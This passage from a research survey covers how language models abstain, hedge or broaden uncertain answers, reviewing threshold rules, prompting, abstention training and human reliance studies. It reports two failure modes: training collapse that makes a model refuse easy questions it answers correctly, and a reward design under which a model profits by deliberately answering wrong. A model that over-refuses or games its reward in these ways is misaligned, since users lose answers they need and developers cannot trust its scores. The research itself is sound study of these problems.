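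The same formula gives the values in the birth date table. The twentieth century has 36,525 days and March 1931 has 31, so "March 1931" scores 1 − log(31) / log(36,525) ≈ 0.67. The score depends on what the reader already knows. For someone who knows that the woman was born in the 1930s, "the early 1930s" scores only 0.11.

Jiang and colleagues instead measure how surprising a claim is, using −log P(claim), where P is the estimated probability of the claim given what the question already reveals. They replace people's names with "PersonX" so that the model making the estimate can't recall the facts. If everyone in Wikidata were equally likely to be the subject, the claim that the person was born in London would have a probability of about 1 in 608 and carry 9.2 bits of information. Dividing this by the 23.6 bits needed to identify one person in the database gives 0.39 again, so the two measures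 differ only in scale when they use the same counts.

On both datasets, the surprise measure fell steadily as λ rose, so the method does trade detail for accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues instead asked Llama to be less specific until it reached a given confidence, the answers quickly lost most of their information. They note in the preprint that the model often replaced names with "someone" or "something".

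Neither measure accounts for whether a claim is true, so a precise false claim scores as well as a precise true one. The counts are also rough. When Goren and colleagues had a GPT-6 Astra agent estimate the same quantities using the web, its information scores were within 0.05 of the Wikidata scores in only about half of 500 cases.

### Selective abstraction in long texts

Conformal filtering deletes doubtful claims from a long answer, along with whatever was right about them. Goren and colleagues instead replace doubtful claims with broader ones, a method they call selective abstraction:

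1. The model writes a response and splits it into single claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of broader versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and gives each one a confidence.
4. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none passes.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into a text.

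The model is given the original claim's confidence when it scores the broader versions, and the prompt instructs it to score more general claims higher. This keeps the scores consistent, but it also means the rise in confidence comes partly from the instructions.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They plotted the share of remaining claims that were wrong against the share of information kept, and calculated the area under this risk-coverage curve. Lower values are better:

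| Questions | Model | Deleting claims | Broadening claims | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-5.2 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 36% |
| | Average of five | 0.472 | 0.385 | 21% |
| Other subjects | GPT-5.2 | 0.140 | 0.125 | 11% |
| | Average of five | 0.258 | 0.221 | 13% |

Broadening claims worked better than deleting them for every model on both sets. The advantage was similar when token probabilities replaced the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't depend on one confidence signal. The gain may be overstated, however, because the fact-checker counted a claim as wrong if it found no support on Wikipedia. It could therefore reject a true but obscure detail and accept a broader version of it.

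The series of broader versions accounts for only part of the benefit, since selective abstraction did only 7% to 8% better on average than letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely. Telling a model to include only information above a stated confidence didn't work, as thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% produced nearly the same results.

Edited text can be better than text with the doubtful claims deleted and still be worse than the original. In a blind test of 100 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the edited response better in 58 cases and the original better in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2's responses, it rated the original better in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited version better in three. On biographies, editing had shown its largest advantage over deletion with GPT-5.2, but that model also made fewer errors to begin with, so there was less to gain from removing detail. Twenty pairs are too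 few for a firm conclusion, but developers should include the unedited response in such comparisons, especially for strong models.

### How confident a vaguer answer has to be

Both methods use the same threshold for exact and broader answers, but a broader answer is usually worth less to the reader. Suppose an exact right answer earns 1 point, a broader right answer earns w and any error loses k. The same reasoning as in Chow's rule gives a threshold of

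t = k / (w + k).

With k = 3, an exact answer needs a confidence above 0.75. If the information scores are used as w, "March 1931" needs 0.82 and "the early 1930s" needs 0.91. If the shares of matching samples are accurate confidence scores, only "the early 1930s" meets its threshold, with a confidence of 0.95. The threshold stays at 0.75 for all three answers only if wrong answers at the broader levels also do proportionally less harm.

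In the running example, the gate scores 360 points by withholding 400 answers. Suppose the system gives broader versions of those answers instead, and 360 are right and 40 are wrong. The wrong answers subtract 120 points, so the change helps only if each right answer is worth more than a third as much as an exact one. If each is worth half as much, the total rises to 420. If readers need exact values, the broader answers are worth nothing and the total falls to 240.

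### Where broader answers fail

Some questions have no useful broader answer. For a yes-or-no question, the only alternative to "yes" or "no" is not to answer, and Jiang and colleagues left these questions out of their test on Natural Questions. Questions that ask for a person's name are also difficult, because the possible people may have little in common. Advice can also become too vague to help. In an example from Goren and colleagues, a user asks why a friend hasn't replied after an argument, and at a threshold of 90 the edited response suggests that the friend "might be experiencing something".

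Broader answers also don't help readers who need an exact value, such as the dose of a medicine. A reply could give both a broad answer and a specific one, for example "She was born in the early 1930s, possibly on 12 March 1931." This gives the reader a firm claim to rely on and an exact date to check. A broader answer alone doesn't show that the model had a more specific guess. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when the system has made an answer less specific.

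Rewriting can also introduce errors. Jiang and colleagues manually checked about 50 broader claims and found that the claims covered 91% of the answers they were meant to cover. But 19% of the answers they covered should have been excluded, so the claims were vaguer than necessary.

Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from one version of a claim to a broader one and found 96% valid. In the rest, the broader claim didn't clearly follow from the narrower one. The model fully preserved about 96% of the selected claims when it combined them into a text, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol.

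Checking claims one at a time can miss a misleading result. In one example, the original response says the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the edited response leaves out the first figure and says only that the campaign generated $2.8 million in the 2010s. A reader would think the campaign raised far less than the original response said.

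## Gating by prompt, by training or by a separate filter

A developer can tell the model in the prompt when to abstain, train it to make that decision, or add a separate filter that scores each finished answer and withholds the doubtful ones. The running example uses a filter. A prompt takes less work to set up because it needs no graded answers, and a model trained to abstain needs no extra component when it runs. But with either of these, the developer has no threshold to adjust directly and has to rely on the model to abstain at the right rate.

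### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If models could apply Chow's rule by themselves, a developer would only have to tell them the penalty for an error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a framework called RiskEval. Their prompt included the scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, minus k points for a wrong one and 0 for "ABSTAIN") and an instruction to give a numerical confidence. They varied k up to 100 and tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

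At a penalty of k = 100, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.99, so a model should abstain on almost all of Humanity's Last Exam. But the models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied Chow's rule to their stated confidence. The table shows the results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + k, so a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold.

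| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with own decisions | Score with Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning version) | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The rule improved all ten models' scores, but none reached zero, the score for always abstaining. Wang and colleagues stress that the models fail to act on useful confidence signals. GPT-5 nano is a good example, since it gave modest confidence scores and answered anyway. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large part of the problem was the confidence itself, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73. Acting on that confidence still lost many points. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were right more often, nine of the ten scored above zero without the rule, averaged across all penalties, and the rule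 added 0.02 to 0.11.

A second version of the prompt told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but this made almost no difference. Both versions also told the models to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged them to answer rather than abstain.

### Paying for abstention and adding norms

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a prompt that asks for a confidence score, states the payoffs, including a reward for abstaining, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and treating all topics "with respect and humility". The main version gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has the higher expected payoff when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, or when p is above 0.7.

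Whenever a model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked it again and required a best guess, so they could tell which abstentions had withheld a right answer. Their score is the share of errors withheld plus the share of right answers kept, minus 1. The example gate withholds 190 of 250 errors and keeps 540 of 750 right answers, so it scores 0.76 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.48. A gate that withholds answers at random scores 0.

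The table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions, many of them about obscure facts. The filter ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and releases the same share of them as I-CALM does.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.35 |
| | Confidence filter | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.48 |
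| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.31 |
| | Confidence filter | 70.6% | 33.0% | 0.33 |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.01 |
| | Confidence filter | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.28 |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.49 |

A plain instruction to admit uncertainty had very different effects on different models, and it silenced Llama almost completely. The I-CALM prompt avoided this. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the score by an average of 28.7% over a filter on the model's own stated confidence. That average combines a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, an old, small model whose stated confidence is a poor signal.

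Zong and colleagues removed one element of the prompt at a time with GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and risk from 36% to 43%. Without the norms, coverage was 68% and risk 42%. Without the confidence score, coverage fell to 25% and the model withheld many more right answers. The full prompt scored best of the four versions, but the score varies with coverage, so part of its lead may come from a better operating point. Plots of risk against abstention for all the payoffs they tried lay close to a single curve, which suggests that the payoffs and norms mainly change how much the model abstains.

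They also tried extreme payoffs, apparently with the norms left out. The threshold column shows when answering would have the higher expected payoff:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Right answers kept | Errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 90.0% | 48.1% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 94.2% | 40.0% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 90.6% | 47.4% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 67.7% | 77.6% |

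Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, just as in RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions, while a model that maximized its expected score would have answered none. The model reacts to the suggestion that abstaining is good and doesn't calculate a threshold from the payoffs.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

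Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a model's confidence does affect its decision to abstain, though the results above might suggest otherwise. They turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded GPT-4o's confidence in its choice, based on token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

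GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. A 0.1 rise in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 percentage points. At a confidence of about 0.77, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information elsewhere.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal state of a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B:

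1. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it only slightly preferred its answer. All 50 answers were right.
2. They averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for high confidence.
3. They added this direction to the hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 new questions.

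The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

This is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention. But the direction comes from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it may partly represent the choice to abstain rather than confidence in the answer. Pushing the model along this direction also acted more like changing its threshold for answering than improving its judgement. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so even at the lowest coverage the model was poor at selecting which questions to skip.

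GPT-4o also left much of the information in its confidence scores unused. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, 30.0% of its responses were right and 13.4% were wrong, so selective risk fell only from 36% to 31%. The same confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If they ranked these answers equally well, a filter that released 434 of every 1,000 answers, as many as GPT-4o gave, would let through at most about 81 errors, compared with GPT-4o's 134.

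### How the findings fit together

The three studies are compatible if a model's confidence affects which questions it skips and the wording of the prompt largely determines how many. When Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's confidence, abstention changed too. Wang and colleagues changed only the penalty, which left confidence the same, so the models would have abstained more only if they had converted a penalty of 100 into a threshold of 0.99 and compared their confidence with it. Zong and colleagues' results with extreme payoffs also suggest that models don't do this.

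In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a confidence threshold and told it to answer only if its confidence was higher. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence then strongly predicted abstention, but the effect depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. They used the one that produced 100% abstention.

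The choice of models matters too. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so their evidence comes from models that used the option to abstain more often. Multiple choice may also make abstaining easier, since the model only has to pick a fifth number. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by giving the same models the same questions with a penalty, a reward for abstaining and a stated threshold in turn.

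A developer who can only change the prompt should therefore ask the model for an answer and a confidence score, then apply the threshold in ordinary code. This filter adjusts exactly as intended, but it is of little use on hard questions unless the scores are recalibrated.

### Training a model to abstain

In the simplest form of abstention training, a developer asks the model a set of training questions, grades the answers and fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. R-Tuning, introduced in 2024, is a well-known version. In the implementation that Zhang and colleagues used to compare trained and filtered abstention, each example contains the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They count "unsure" as an abstention.

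In the running example, this would label 750 questions "sure" and 250 "unsure". Like fixed examples of hedging, these labels can go out of date as the model trains. Training on an "unsure" example also teaches the model the correct answer while training it to express doubt about that answer.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by grading the model's own responses during training. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model responds to each question several times, and training makes responses that score above the average for that question more likely. With these rewards k is 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

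A higher reward for abstaining should make the trained model answer less often. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with each reward, for each combination of three starting models and three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage differed by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose instead of falling, from 38% with the lowest reward to 46% with the highest.

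They also tried abstention rewards closer to −1 with Qwen2.5 7B. At exactly −1, an abstention scored the same as an error, and the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although the confidence threshold for answering at that reward is only 0.05. Raising the reward further made little difference.

### Why the answer rate is hard to set

This is probably partly due to how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers, which earn −1 each, and one abstention. If the abstention earns −0.9, the average is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the abstention's scaled score is 0.08 / 0.04 = 2. If the abstention earns 0, its scaled score is 0.8 / 0.4, which is also 2. In groups like this one, any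 reward above −1 encourages abstention equally strongly, so the exact reward matters only in groups that also contain right answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a related result for models that rarely answer. If a group of G responses contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's scaled score is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. With eight responses, the scaled score is ±2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 wants a threshold of 0.9, but training here applies a threshold of 0.5.

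Che and colleagues also show how a penalty can push a model towards refusing everything. Suppose the running example's model is trained with k = 5, which gives a threshold of 0.83. Answering all 1,000 questions scores 750 − 5 × 250 = −500, always abstaining scores 0 and the example gate scores 240. An ideal learner would do at least as well as the gate. In practice, a model may become less likely to answer any question, easy or hard, because the same parameters affect both. The score then climbs from −500 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart even as the model stops giving its good answers.

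Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it is slow to recover. If P is its probability of answering, the reward signal on that decision is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. Developers usually add a KL anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the anchor's pull on this decision contains the same factor, so it fades along with the reward signal.

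Their theory requires three conditions for a collapse:

- answering every question must lose points on average;
- easy and hard questions must share the part of the model that decides whether to answer;
- abstention must be an action that the model chooses during training.

An experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B tested the prediction with a mixture of easy and hard questions. For 500 new questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that differed only in removing the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

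A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, then began to answer again. The median probability eventually returned to 1.0, and the average was 0.65. This was a single run, so it shows only that recovery is possible.

Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL's models don't collapse completely. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so the scaling doesn't change its intended threshold, and its training questions may be easy enough that answering earns more reward on average than refusing. Their theory therefore explains a drift towards total refusal better than it explains why TruthRL's answer rate settles in a narrow range. Their tests were also limited to one family of models, a question mix chosen to produce the collapse and a first token that could only mean "answer" or "refuse".

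UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, is designed to prevent the problem by adjusting the reward for abstention during training. Its results were erratic in tests by Zhang and colleagues. After this training, Qwen3 8B answered 41% of the questions on PopQA, and 72% of those answers were wrong. With a filter on the original model, 52% would have been wrong at the same coverage.

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the system applies a threshold only when people use it. Training rewards the confidence with a Brier score and adds a separate reward for right answers. Without the second reward, the model could earn more by deliberately answering wrong. If it has a 30% chance of being right and says so, its expected Brier reward is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence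 of zero earns 1. Adding 2 points for a right answer raises the expected reward for the honest attempt to 1.39, which is more than the deliberately wrong answer earns.

With this method, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, while its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A linear probe read the confidence from the model's hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could express that confidence in words.

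### Better answers or better abstention

Abstention training can still reduce errors more than a filter. TruthRL's average risk across the nine combinations of model and dataset was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for a semantic entropy filter on the original models at matched coverage. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used their risk formula, which separates better answers (G_ans) from better choices about what to withhold (G_dis).

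The example gate has a G_ans of 0 and a risk of 0.10. Suppose training also corrected 30 of the 60 released errors and changed nothing else. G_ans would rise to 30/600 = 0.05 and the risk would fall to 0.05, even though the system would withhold the same questions.

TruthRL's advantage came from this kind of change. The model learned to give better answers, with an average G_ans of 0.05, but it chose when to abstain only about as well as a good filter. Its G_dis, the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong, averaged 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for a filter that used semantic entropy and 59.5% for a weaker one that used token probability.

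### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

This result led Zhang and colleagues to separate the two jobs in a method they call TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select":

1. Reinforcement learning trains the model only to answer correctly, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.
2. A confidence score and an adjustable threshold decide which answers to release.

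TAPS was compared with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO using the same starting models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) and the same training questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The table gives average risk at each trained method's coverage. Both filter columns use a probe on the hidden states.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Filter on original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
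| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had a lower average risk than R-Tuning (by 8.1 percentage points), TruthRL (by 1.5) and UCPO (by 9.4). Developers can also adjust its coverage by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on the untrained model, so they are weak baselines.

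The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its whole advantage came from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, its risk averaged 0.3 points higher. These results support treating the two methods as about equal on risk and preferring TAPS mainly for its adjustable coverage.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points and lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with a filter on the original model. But it also weakened some confidence signals, especially for Llama, where semantic entropy, P(True) and token probability often ranked answers much less well after training. A probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model. A developer who updates a model should therefore refit and retest its filter, even if the new model is more accurate.

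A filter gives less control when the model already abstains, because it can withhold more answers but can't release answers the model never gave. If TruthRL settles at 20% coverage, as it did with Qwen models on PopQA, a user willing to accept more errors for more answers has no way to get those extra answers.

### Training the filter instead

Terven and colleagues trained a separate filter without changing the answering model. The filter is a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights, trained on four graded answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to abstain, in four variants that differed in how they grouped responses and whether the penalty matched the threshold stated in the prompt.

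Coverage and utility in the table are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and risk is the total number of errors divided by the total number of answers released:

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Risk | Utility | NQ-Open utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
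| Recalibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the P(True) filter and made fewer errors. Almost all the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, where the P(True) filter released almost nothing. The 0.65 threshold gives clearer evidence that the selector separates correct from incorrect answers better, because both methods released about 41% of the answers there. The selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the P(True) filter.

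Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt alone did, but it didn't beat the simple filter. The differences between the four variants weren't reliable. Matching the penalty to the stated threshold raised utility in two training runs and lowered it in the third.

Changing the threshold in the prompt also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the penalty matched the threshold and by 2.2 when the penalty was fixed. Terven and colleagues suggest one possible cause. At a threshold of 0.65, a right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 0.85, they score 0.15 and −0.85. The gap is 1 point in both cases, so subtracting the group's average cancels out the threshold if every response in the group is an answer. The model can learn about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers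 and abstentions.

On NQ-Open, the selector did better than the P(True) filter but worse than always abstaining. After the partial manual review, its utility was −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. The interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether the selector was slightly harmful or slightly useful.

### How far these comparisons reach

Terven and colleagues didn't give the two approaches equal training budgets. The selector learned from 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement-learning run used 504, after they halved the number to save time. Even so, the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, compared with 1.9 hours for three selector runs. Longer training might have produced a model that abstained better, so the study shows that a filter is the better choice on a small training budget, but not which approach would work better on a large one.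 It also covers only one model and three repetitions of each method.

Zhang and colleagues used more training and more models, but none had more than 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it on questions from the same dataset, so their results don't show how well TAPS works on unfamiliar questions. They also left out questions on which any method gave an invalid response, which keeps the comparison fair but hides failures that users would see.

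Both studies used short factual questions without access to documents or search. In a long answer or a multi-step task, a filter has to score many claims or actions, and a model that learns to abstain partway through might avoid work that a filter would discard only at the end. TAPS may also improve leading commercial models less, because their developers have already trained them heavily for accuracy. Outside developers usually can't fit a probe to those models, so they would need another confidence signal or a separately trained selector.

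## How readers respond to confident and hedged answers

A hedge limits an answer's force only if it changes what someone believes or does. Decisiveness scores don't measure this, because they rate only the wording. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedges on a model's wrong answers lowered readers' impression of the model's confidence by 50 points, but lowered their estimate that the answers were correct by only 17. The earlier comparison of hedging with silence used invented reader reactions, which experiments with people can replace with measured ones.

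### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about how to act. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It can fail through overreliance (accepting wrong answers) or underreliance (rejecting right ones).

A hedge usually makes people accept fewer answers of both kinds. Take the 400 doubtful answers in the running example, of which 210 are right and 190 wrong. Suppose readers accept 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones when the model states them plainly. Rejecting a right answer costs 1 point and accepting a wrong one costs 3. Two groups of readers then react differently to the same hedge:

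| What readers get | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 21 | 152 | 477 |
| Hedges, group A (accepts 60% of right, 40% of wrong) | 84 | 76 | 312 |
| Hedges, group B (accepts 50% of right, 70% of wrong) | 105 | 133 | 504 |
| No answer | 210 | 0 | 210 |

Hedging cuts the harm to group A by about a third. Group B accepts 19 fewer wrong answers but rejects 84 more right ones, so its total harm rises. Hedging would help group B only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 4.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For group A, the threshold is 0.83 times. Overreliance falls in both groups, so measuring it alone would not show that hedging helps group A and harms group B.

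Giving no answer does the least harm here, because even group A accepts 40% of the wrong answers. Hedging worked better than giving no answer in the earlier example because those readers checked most hedged answers before using them.

### Medical questions with random hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether people check an AI's answers. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were assigned to right and wrong answers at random.

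People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. They also answered more accurately, with 72.8% correct compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these weren't statistically significant. Agreement overstates reliance, since people without the system gave the same answer as it did 58.4% of the time.

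An exploratory analysis separates the two failures. The questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a question wrong when the system was wrong had given the system's answer:

| Hedge | Wording of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Plain | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| | Hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | Plain | 94.8% | 67.2% |
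| | Hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The hedges were random, so they gave no information about whether an answer was right. Readers still rejected more of the wrong hedged answers than the right ones. If they had discounted every hedged answer, they would have rejected both at similar rates. The hedges probably prompted them to check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones.

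These estimates rest on only four questions of each kind. People still relied too much on the AI when it hedged, accepting about half of its wrong answers, while people without the AI gave the same wrong answers only about 35% of the time. The group without the AI also had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.2%, although an AI that was right more than half the time would have been more useful to the other groups.

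### When the model decides where to hedge

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* compares perfectly placed hedges with hedges that a model placed using its own uncertainty. When the experimenters hedged every wrong answer and no right ones, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right answers fell only slightly, from 79% to 74%.

Of the answers that the model itself chose to hedge, 69% were wrong. Readers accepted 41% of these wrong answers, down from 57% without hedges, but they also accepted only 49% of the right answers that it hedged, down from 87%. For every 100 hedges, readers would accept about 11 fewer wrong answers and reject about 12 more right ones. The hedges would reduce harm only if accepting a wrong answer were slightly more harmful than rejecting a right one. Readers also accepted more of the wrong answers that the model didn't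 hedge (62%, up from 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. The differences between the model's hedges and no hedges weren't statistically significant, so a larger experiment could show a better or worse balance.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after making bad decisions.

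### What people think a model knows

Readers also misjudge answers that contain no hedge. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

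In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The judgments of the 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out most of the useful information in the models' confidence. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The size of that overestimate may differ in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions from across the whole range of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

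In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in confidence and length. Readers believed explanations with "I am somewhat sure" more than those with "I am not sure", and believed those with "I am sure" most. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. But longer explanations did not help them spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. Justifying a hedged answer at length may therefore offset part of the hedge's effect.

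Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so no reader used a system that always matched them. In these ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations.

However, their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Doubting the model's answer does little to help people who have no better source of information. Kim and colleagues let their participants search the web, which may be why hedges made those participants more accurate.

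### Words, percentages and marks on single claims

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people chose to rely on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
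| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points, though they seem to mean almost the same thing. All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so one or two people could account for the smaller gaps.

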